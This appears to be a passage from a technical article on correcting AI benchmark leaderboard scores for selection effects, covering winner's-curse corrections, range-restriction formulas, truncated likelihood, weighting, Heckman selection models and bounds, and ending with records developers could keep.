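If the assumed distribution is right, selection causes no bias on average, because the estimate already allows for the luck that a high score tends to contain. But the analyst has to estimate the distribution from the leaderboard, and a simple curve can fit the table as a whole while missing a cluster of similar models at the top. This is probably why the method removed only 22 per cent of the inflation in the simulation. With 173 models of very different ability, the method treats most differences in score as real and shrinks the scores very little.

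Andrews and colleagues found a similar weakness when they simulated choosing neighbourhoods by children's later incomes in the 50 largest US commuting areas. Empirical Bayes intervals contained the true value from 1 per cent to over 80 per cent of the time, depending on the area. On average, they contained it least often where the true distribution was furthest from the bell curve that the method assumes.

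### Allowing for the runner-up

Andrews and colleagues developed a method that does not assume any distribution of abilities. If the runner-up scored 78, the winner must have scored more than 78, so its possible scores follow a bell curve with everything below 78 cut off. The method finds the ability for which half of these possible scores would be above the winner's actual score and half below.

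The size of the correction then depends on the winner's lead. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the correction is 0.03 points for a four-point lead, 1.7 points for a one-point lead, and 5.3 points for a 0.4-point lead. A strong model would usually win by more than 0.4 points, so such a narrow win is more typical of a weaker model that was just lucky enough to come first. For an exact tie, like the one at the top of SWE-bench Verified, the method gives no finite estimate.

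This *conditional inference* is right on average for each possible winner separately, which is a stronger guarantee than most leaderboard users need. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method that guarantees accuracy only on average across all possible winners and limits how far the estimate can move. In the neighbourhood data, the usual 95 per cent intervals were 1.1 percentile points wide on average, compared with 3.6 for the hybrid method and 21.5 for conditional inference.

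Both versions require knowing the rule that picked the winner and having good estimates of the noise. They also assume that scores are roughly normal, which is doubtful on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on this assumption are usually far too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items.

The job-training trial, JOBSTART, also shows that disappointing follow-up results can have causes other than the winner's curse. In the 1980s, one of its 13 sites raised participants' earnings by over $6,500, while the others had little effect. When the US government copied that site's programme at 12 new sites, the estimated effect was a $1,135 fall in earnings, which is not clearly different from zero. The winner's curse does not seem to explain the difference, because the original site's lead was so large that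 the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the programme's effects were different at the new sites. If a clear leader does badly on a retest, an analyst should likewise look for causes other than luck, such as a change in the test set-up.

*Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) offers similar corrections for models ranked lower on a leaderboard. Scores near the bottom tend to be too low, because bad luck helped put those models there.

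### How many tasks a benchmark needs

Among closely matched models, the winner's inflation is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. To keep the expected inflation below ε points, a benchmark needs about

N = (δ/ε)²

tasks, where δ is the current inflation multiplied by the square root of the current number of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues used the first-place correction of 1.12 points, which makes δ about 25. Reducing the inflation to half a point would take roughly 2,500 tasks, and reducing it to a tenth of a point about 63,000.

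These figures are probably too low if the leaders are nearly tied. In that case, the resampling method recovers only about 81 per cent of the inflation, and allowing for the rest raises the number of tasks needed by about half. If the leaders really differ, a larger benchmark will eventually separate them, and the inflation will then fall faster than the formula predicts. New tasks from the same 12 software projects may also help less than tasks from new projects.

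### Problems that resampling cannot correct

RULER covers only the models on the leaderboard. If the leader is the best of several variants that its company tested privately, its score also includes luck from that selection. An analyst who doesn't know how many variants there were can still ask how many would make the lead unconvincing. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* plots this number as a curve that rises with the correlation between the variants' scores.

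On the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, one model led the next by 3.01 standard errors. If the two were equally good, a lead that large would have a probability of about 0.0013. With 27 variants tried, the probability is still at most 27 × 0.0013, or 3.5 per cent, so the lead is convincing whatever the correlation between the variants' scores. A lead of 2.61 standard errors on the first version of the leaderboard is convincing with 27 variants only if their scores have a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 under a stricter calculation.

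Outsiders can't measure that correlation, and even developers can easily measure the wrong one. In one family of five variants, the variants' answers to all the questions in two tests had a typical correlation of 0.90, but the scores that would determine the ranking had a correlation of only 0.46. The ranking gave both tests equal weight, so GSM8K produced 91 per cent of the noise with only 9 per cent of the questions. The variants were also less alike on GSM8K.

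Developers can also tune a system to a test by running it repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise the score. Suppose a change has no real benefit but alters the result on 5 per cent of 500 tasks, for better or worse at random. The score typically moves by about one point, and keeping the change only when the score rises adds 0.4 points on average. The developer can then repeat the process with another change. Resampling can't detect this gain because every draw comes from the same 500 tasks the developer used for tuning.

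The same is true if a model saw the tasks during training. Four days before the February snapshot, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for at least some tasks. Of the 138 often-failed tasks that OpenAI audited, 59.4 per cent (about 82) had the flaws mentioned earlier, which made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0 per cent leaves only 15 failures, so if Vals AI used the same tests, the model must have passed at least 67 of those 82 tasks. It may have remembered the solutions or become better at guessing what the tests required.

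OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 per cent of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. Xu and colleagues' correction lowers the top SWE-bench Pro score in their data from 44.3 to 43.4 per cent, but it can't separate a model's real failures from correct solutions that a faulty test rejected.

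## Estimating the spread before selection

To estimate the spread of scores in the whole candidate pool, an analyst needs some information about the candidates that never reached the leaderboard. Correcting a leader's score for luck does not provide this information. The right method depends on what information is available.

| What the analyst has | Method |
|---|---|
| The rejected candidates themselves | Test them, or a random sample of them |
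| The gate rule and every candidate's gate score | Range-restriction correction |
| The gate rule, but only the survivors' scores | Truncated likelihood |
| Each survivor's chance of passing | Weighting |
| Some facts about every candidate, but not the rule | Heckman's selection model |
| Only the number of candidates | Bounds |

### Testing the rejected candidates

A developer that kept its rejected models can simply test them. If a share p of the pool passed, the pool's variance is

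pv₁ + (1 − p)v₀ + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)²,

where m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the survivors' scores, and m₀ and v₀ are those of the rejected candidates. In the earlier example, the pool had a mean of 60, a standard deviation of 10 and a gate at 60. The survivors average 68, the rejected candidates average 52, and the variance within each group is about 36. The gap between the groups adds 64, which brings the total to 100.

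Testing a random sample of the rejected candidates is often enough. If the developer already knows the survivors' figures precisely, testing ten rejects from this pool would typically be enough to estimate the pool's standard deviation to within about a point. The estimate fails if someone picks the most interesting rejects instead of sampling at random, or if the developer has already deleted many of the models drawn.

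Psychologists face the same problem with entrance tests, because they rarely see how the people who failed would have done. One exception dates from the Second World War, when the US Army let 1,036 soldiers into pilot training whatever their scores on the aptitude tests. Wiberg and Sundström (2009), in *A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range*, report that one selection test's correlation with performance in training was 0.18 among the soldiers the usual rules would have admitted and 0.64 among all of them. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, add that higher scores on another test seemed to predict failure in the first group but predicted success in the full group.

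### Correcting with the gate scores

A developer often has coding scores for every candidate, because the gate used them, but mathematics scores only for the candidates that passed. A gate on coding alone does not change the line that predicts mathematics scores from coding scores, or the scatter around it, so the analyst can extend the line to the rejected candidates.

Let r be the correlation among survivors and u the pool's standard deviation of gate scores divided by the survivors'. The correlation in the pool is then

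R = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

Karl Pearson published this formula in 1903, but psychologists call it *Thorndike's Case 2*, after Robert Thorndike, whose 1949 textbook popularized it. When a gate keeps the top half of a normally distributed pool, u is 1.66. In the earlier example, the correlation among survivors was 0.51, so the numerator is 0.85, the denominator is 1.21, and R is 0.70, the correlation in the full pool.

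Multiplying the survivors' standard deviation in mathematics, 8.3, by the fraction's denominator, 1.21, also gives the pool's standard deviation, about 10.

Gross and Fleischman give two conditions for the formula in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*. The relationship must be a straight line with equal scatter along it, and selection must depend on the gate score alone. The scores don't have to be normally distributed. A curve in the survivors' scatterplot, or scatter that widens towards one end, suggests that the first condition has failed. The second is harder to check, but a survivor with a gate score below the supposed cutoff shows that something else influenced the decision.

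Wiberg and Sundström could test the formula on real people because in 2006 the Swedish road authority let 2,254 learner drivers take the practical test even if they had failed the theory test. Across all of them, theory scores correlated at −0.28 with the number of weaknesses the examiner found. Among the 1,535 who had passed the theory test, the correlation was only −0.12, and correcting it with Case 2 gave −0.24.

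A second method, which filled in the missing practical results, gave −0.28, but the exact match may be a coincidence. Both methods extend the same line, so they should nearly agree. Filling each gap with the predicted value, without any scatter, would make the correlation look stronger, at about −0.29.

The correction worked as well as it did because the researchers had the theory scores of those who failed. If they had known only the pass rate and assumed a normal distribution, they would have estimated u as 1.45 instead of 2.06 and got a corrected value of −0.17.

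The spread should also be measured in the pool from which the selection was made. Carretta and Ree give the example of a law school that wants to know how well an admission test predicts its students' grades. The school should use the spread of scores among its own applicants, because the spread among everyone who takes the test nationally is wider and would probably make the correction too large. Likewise, when a developer selects from its own model variants, the spread of scores across all models on a public leaderboard is a poor substitute for the spread across those variants.

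When few models pass selection, the corrected correlation is imprecise even if every assumption holds. If the 0.51 came from 50 models, its 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.69, and the interval for the corrected correlation would run from 0.42 to 0.85. When selection acted on a third score, *Two approaches for computing standard errors and confidence intervals for correlations* (Kennet-Cohen, Kleper and Turvall, 2020) proposes a large-sample formula as an alternative to the bootstrap.

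### Gates on several scores

Case 2 multiplies the survivors' correlation by a positive number, so it can never change the sign. This is a problem when a gate selects on a total. For example, keeping the top half of a pool by the sum of two unrelated skills creates a correlation of −0.47 between them among the survivors. Case 2 would change this to −0.54, further from the true value of zero.

The *Pearson–Lawley* method handles gates on one or more scores and any number of other tests. It takes three steps:

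1. Among survivors, calculate the slopes B that best predict the other tests from the gate scores. In matrix form, B = V⁻¹C, where V holds the variances and covariances of the survivors' gate scores and C holds the covariances of those scores with the other tests.
2. Calculate the same table of gate scores for the whole pool, P. The pool's covariances between the gate scores and the other tests are PB.
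3. Let W hold the survivors' variances and covariances on the other tests. The pool's are W + Bᵀ(P − V)B.

In the example of the total, suppose each skill has a variance of 1 in the pool. Each skill rises by half a point for every point on the total. The gate reduced the variance of the total from 2 to 0.73, a drop of 1.27, and left the survivors with a covariance of −0.32 between the skills. The third step adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.27, or 0.32, which returns the covariance to zero.

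Held and Foley (1994), in *Explanations for Accuracy of the General Multivariate Formulas*, tried both methods on the aptitude scores of 147,288 applicants to the US Navy. They simulated selection that kept between 10 and 90 per cent of applicants. Every corrected correlation was closer to the full-group value than the uncorrected one, and the multivariate method was generally more accurate. Case 2 overestimated the correlation when selection was strict and the scores used for selection bunched towards the top of their range. Scores on many AI benchmarks bunch in this way as they approach the maximum.

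Johnson, Deary and Bouchard (2017), in *Have standard formulas correcting correlations for range restriction been adequately tested?*, are much less optimistic. They took 436 adults' results on 42 cognitive tests and drew two subsamples that imitated how people volunteer for research. About two-thirds of the correlations were stronger in the subsamples than in the full group, although the formulas assume that selection weakens them. Corrections often made the estimates worse.

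Johnson and colleagues had mild selection and small samples, so chance differences probably outweighed the effect they were trying to correct. In the Navy study, selection was strong and the samples were large. A developer with a few dozen survivors is closer to Johnson and colleagues' situation, and should follow their advice to compare Case 2 with a maximum-likelihood estimate before trusting either.

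### How the gate changes a test's apparent value

Small's simulation of university admissions shows how much the choice of admission rule matters. Among all applicants, test scores and research experience each have a correlation of 0.50 with later performance. Each rule below admits 23 per cent of the applicants.

| Admission rule | Test's correlation with performance among those admitted |
|---|---|
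| Equal minimum for test and experience | 0.36 |
| Minimum for the test twice as high | 0.25 |
| Test × experience | 0.22 |
| Test + experience | 0.20 |
| Test counted twice + experience | 0.03 |

The test is equally useful in every row. It looks worthless in the last row because the department relied on it too heavily and admitted students with high test scores but little experience. In the weaker half of that group, the correlation is −0.30, so higher test scores seem to predict worse performance.

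Case 2 would raise the 0.03 to only about 0.04. Applying Pearson–Lawley to both traits, with the spreads that the admission rule implies, gives 0.47. This is slightly below 0.50, partly because performance in Small's simulation does not follow a straight line.

The same thing could happen to an AI benchmark. If developers choose which models to release mainly by their scores on one coding benchmark, those scores may hardly predict how useful the released models are to programmers. Critics could then dismiss the benchmark as meaningless, even though developers had relied on it to choose those models.

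### Subtracting noise from a log that was already gated

Analysts often want to correct a correlation for measurement noise as well as for selection, and the order of the two corrections affects the result. To estimate the correlation between mathematics scores and true coding ability, they divide the correlation by the square root of the coding test's reliability, which is 0.8 in the worked example. Carretta and Ree advise correcting for range first when selection was based on a measured score. In the example, the range correction raises the correlation from 0.51 to 0.70, and the noise correction then raises it to 0.78. The reverse order gives 0.75.

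The error can be far larger when the analyst subtracts noise without correcting for the gate at all. Schultzberg describes this problem for his own method of learning from a log of past product changes. Many companies A/B test only changes that have already passed an informal check, so the log omits the changes that failed it.

In his example, true evaluation gains and true benefits each have a variance of 1, their squared correlation is 0.6, and the noise in each measurement has a variance of 0.5. The earlier gate let through only changes with an above-average measured gain. For a normal pool, the figures are:

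| Quantity | All changes | Changes in the log | After subtracting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of evaluation gains | 1.5 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| Variance of benefits | 1.5 | 1.245 | 0.745 |
| Covariance | 0.775 | 0.281 | 0.281 |

The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances, which is about 2.4 here. A squared correlation can't exceed 1, so the method replaces the table with the nearest valid one, which gives a squared correlation of 1. The company would conclude that its evaluation predicts benefits perfectly, and might then ship changes too readily.

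The subtraction gives the wrong answer because the gate has already removed some of the noise and, as in the worked example, made noise and true gain negatively correlated. The true gains in the log have a variance of 0.58, and the subtraction removes nearly all of it.

Schultzberg's repair is a *truncated likelihood*. It starts from the fact that a change with a measured gain below the cutoff c could not have entered the log. For each logged change, the analyst takes the bivariate normal density of its two measurements and divides by the probability of passing:

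f(gain, benefit)/P(gain ≥ c).

The analyst holds the noise variances fixed at their known values and searches for the unknown means and covariances of the true effects that make the whole log most probable. With enough data, this recovers the 0.6 if the model is right.

The repair needs the old cutoff, which a company may no longer know. It also assumes that the effects are normally distributed and that the size of the noise is unrelated to them. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, which had no earlier gate, a fifth of the changes came from a second group whose evaluation gains predicted benefits only weakly. The noise correction still estimated the overall squared correlation well, at 0.34 when the true value was 0.33, but 26 per cent of the shipped changes were harmful, although the method was supposed to limit this to 10 per cent.

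If the subtraction often gives an impossible table when the analyst resamples the log, there may have been an earlier gate. Small samples can produce the same result, so this is not proof. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) describes how the standard noise correction can return a correlation above 1 in ordinary data.

### Working from the survivors' scores alone

An analyst who knows the cutoff but has no scores from the rejected candidates can also use a truncated likelihood to estimate the spread of a single score. In *Correcting for Restriction of Range in Both X and Y*, Alexander, Hanges and Alliger show how to estimate the pool's unknown variances from the selected sample. If the pool's scores are normally distributed and selection uses a single lower cutoff, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the pool whose selected candidates would have the observed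 mean and standard deviation.

The calculation depends on the ratio of the survivors' standard deviation to their average lead over the gate:

| Share of pool that passed | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.76 |
| 25% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.87 |

The worked example's ratio of 0.76 correctly implies that the pool had a standard deviation of 10 and that half of it passed. But if chance had raised the survivors' standard deviation from 6.0 to 6.6, the estimated pool would have a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 13.4, and only a quarter of it would have passed. An error of that size would be common with 50 survivors. If the ratio reaches 1, the likelihood has no finite solution, a sign that the pool is not normal or the sample is too small.

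Knowing how many candidates there were helps a lot. If half of them passed, the analyst can divide the survivors' standard deviation by 0.60 to estimate the spread before selection. A measured value of 6.6 would then give 11 instead of 13.4.

### When passing was partly random

Some gates let candidates through with a known probability, for instance because the developer releases a random share of those below the cutoff. The analyst can then weight each survivor by 1/π, where π is its probability of passing, so that it also represents similar candidates that did not pass. The analyst calculates the mean and variance with these weights.

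Suppose a developer with 40 candidate models publishes all 20 that score above 60 and a random four of the 20 that score below. The upper group averages 68 and the lower group 52, each with a standard deviation of 6. With equal weights, the 24 published models have a mean of 65.3 and a standard deviation of 8.5. Giving each of the four low scorers a weight of 5 restores the full pool's mean of 60 and standard deviation of 10.

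This method does not assume a bell curve or a straight line, but it needs the right probabilities. The weights should add up to about the number of candidates, here 20 + 4 × 5 = 40. If they don't, the developer probably did not follow its stated rule. Unequal weights also make the estimate noisier. The 24 models provide about as much information on the mean as 13 equally weighted ones. If one or two models have most of the weight, the result depends almost entirely on their scores.

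Weighting cannot restore candidates that had no chance of passing, because their weight would be 1/0 and no survivor comes from their part of the pool. If the developer never publishes a score below 50, perfect weights will recover a mean of 62.9 and a standard deviation of 7.9, which are correct only for candidates above 50. More survivors would make those figures more precise, but the figures would still exclude the candidates below 50. Randomized audits avoid the problem by giving every candidate in the audited group some chance of selection.

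### When the rule is unknown

The economist James Heckman developed his *selection model* in the 1970s for problems such as estimating what people who don't work would earn if they did. For AI models, it requires some facts about every candidate, such as its size and training date, and the outcome for those that passed. A simple version has four steps:

1. Using all candidates, estimate each one's probability of passing as Φ(a), where a is a weighted sum of the known facts.
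2. For each survivor, calculate λ = φ(a)/Φ(a). This is the i of the earlier truncation formula, for a pool of which a share Φ(a) passes.
3. Find the line that best predicts the survivors' outcomes from the relevant facts and λ. The coefficient of λ, called b, measures how strongly the unobserved reasons for passing go with the outcome.
4. Add b² times the average of λ(λ + a) to the variance of the survivors' outcomes around that line. The sum estimates the variance in the whole pool that the facts do not explain.

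If half the candidates pass and no known fact distinguishes them, λ is 0.80 for everyone. In the example of coding and mathematics, b would be 7, so selection would have raised the average mathematics score by 5.6 points and removed 31 of the 100 units of variance. But step 3 could not estimate b, because λ is the same for every survivor and so can't explain differences between them.

Adding model size as a fact helps little, because size affects mathematics scores directly and λ would then depend on size alone. Where the chance of passing is between 16 and 84 per cent, λ is almost a straight-line function of a, with a correlation of about −0.99. The calculation can therefore hardly separate the effect of selection from the effect of size unless it relies on the exact shape of the bell curve.

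The statistical model therefore needs a variable that affects passing but not the outcome. Suppose a shortage of servers forces the developer to release fewer AI models in some months. Two AI models of the same size then have different chances of passing depending on the month. If those released during a shortage are better at mathematics, selection can explain the difference. But the shortage must not affect mathematics scores in any other way. If it also cut training short, the estimated selection effect would wrongly include the damage.

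It cannot be proven from the data that such a variable has no direct effect. A result that changes sharply with a different variable is a warning sign. So is a correlation stuck at plus or minus one, which happened in most of the attempts on public benchmark tables.

Psychologists have a shortcut for cases where they know both tests' standard deviations in the pool but not what the gate acted on. If q₁ and q₂ are the survivors' standard deviations divided by the pool's, the correlation in the pool is

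R = rq₁q₂ + √((1 − q₁²)(1 − q₂²)).

This method is exact for a normal pool if selection acted on a single score that goes up with both tests. It gives no estimate if selection appears to have widened the spread of one test and narrowed the other's. A version that also allows for noise failed slightly more than half the time in Johnson and colleagues' data, mainly because the selected group was more spread out than the full one. *Revisiting Case IV* criticises another correction for unobserved selection because it relies on the untestable assumption that the unknown selection variable is linked to performance only through the test.

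An analyst with no credible model can still calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest values consistent with the known facts. Suppose 20 of 40 candidates passed a test scored from 0 to 100, and the scores of those who passed had a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 6.

| Known about the 20 rejected candidates | Pool's mean | Pool's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 to 84 | 4 to 38 |
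| All scored below 60 | 34 to 64 | 6 to 34 |
| All scored between 25 and 60 | 46.5 to 64 | 6 to 22 |

The bounds are wrong only if the stated facts are wrong, but they are often too wide to support a conclusion. Even the bounds in the last row are consistent with a pool whose scores were no more spread out than the survivors' scores. Researchers in other fields are still working on bounds, as in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026).

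### What a developer has to record

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied Case 2 or Pearson–Lawley to AI models. The closest work from 2026 is the attempt to fit Heckman's model to benchmark tables and Schultzberg's truncated likelihood, which he sets out but does not try on a real log. Part of the reason may be that developers seldom publish the figures these methods need. Four records would make most of them possible:

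- **The number of candidates.** The count should include runs that the developer stopped early. Without it, an analyst can't calculate the share that passed, check a set of weights or set useful bounds.
- **The gate rule.** The developer should write down which score it used, the cutoff, any exceptions and, if passing was partly random, the probabilities. It should also keep old rules when it changes them, since a log may contain candidates from several periods.
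- **The gate scores of the rejected candidates.** These give the pool's actual spread, so nobody has to assume a bell curve. A summary with the mean, standard deviation and correlations would be enough for Case 2 and Pearson–Lawley, and would not require the developer to identify unreleased models.
- **Test items kept for retesting.** These should have played no part in training or selection. The developer should keep the rejected models' weights as well, so that it can test them on the same items.
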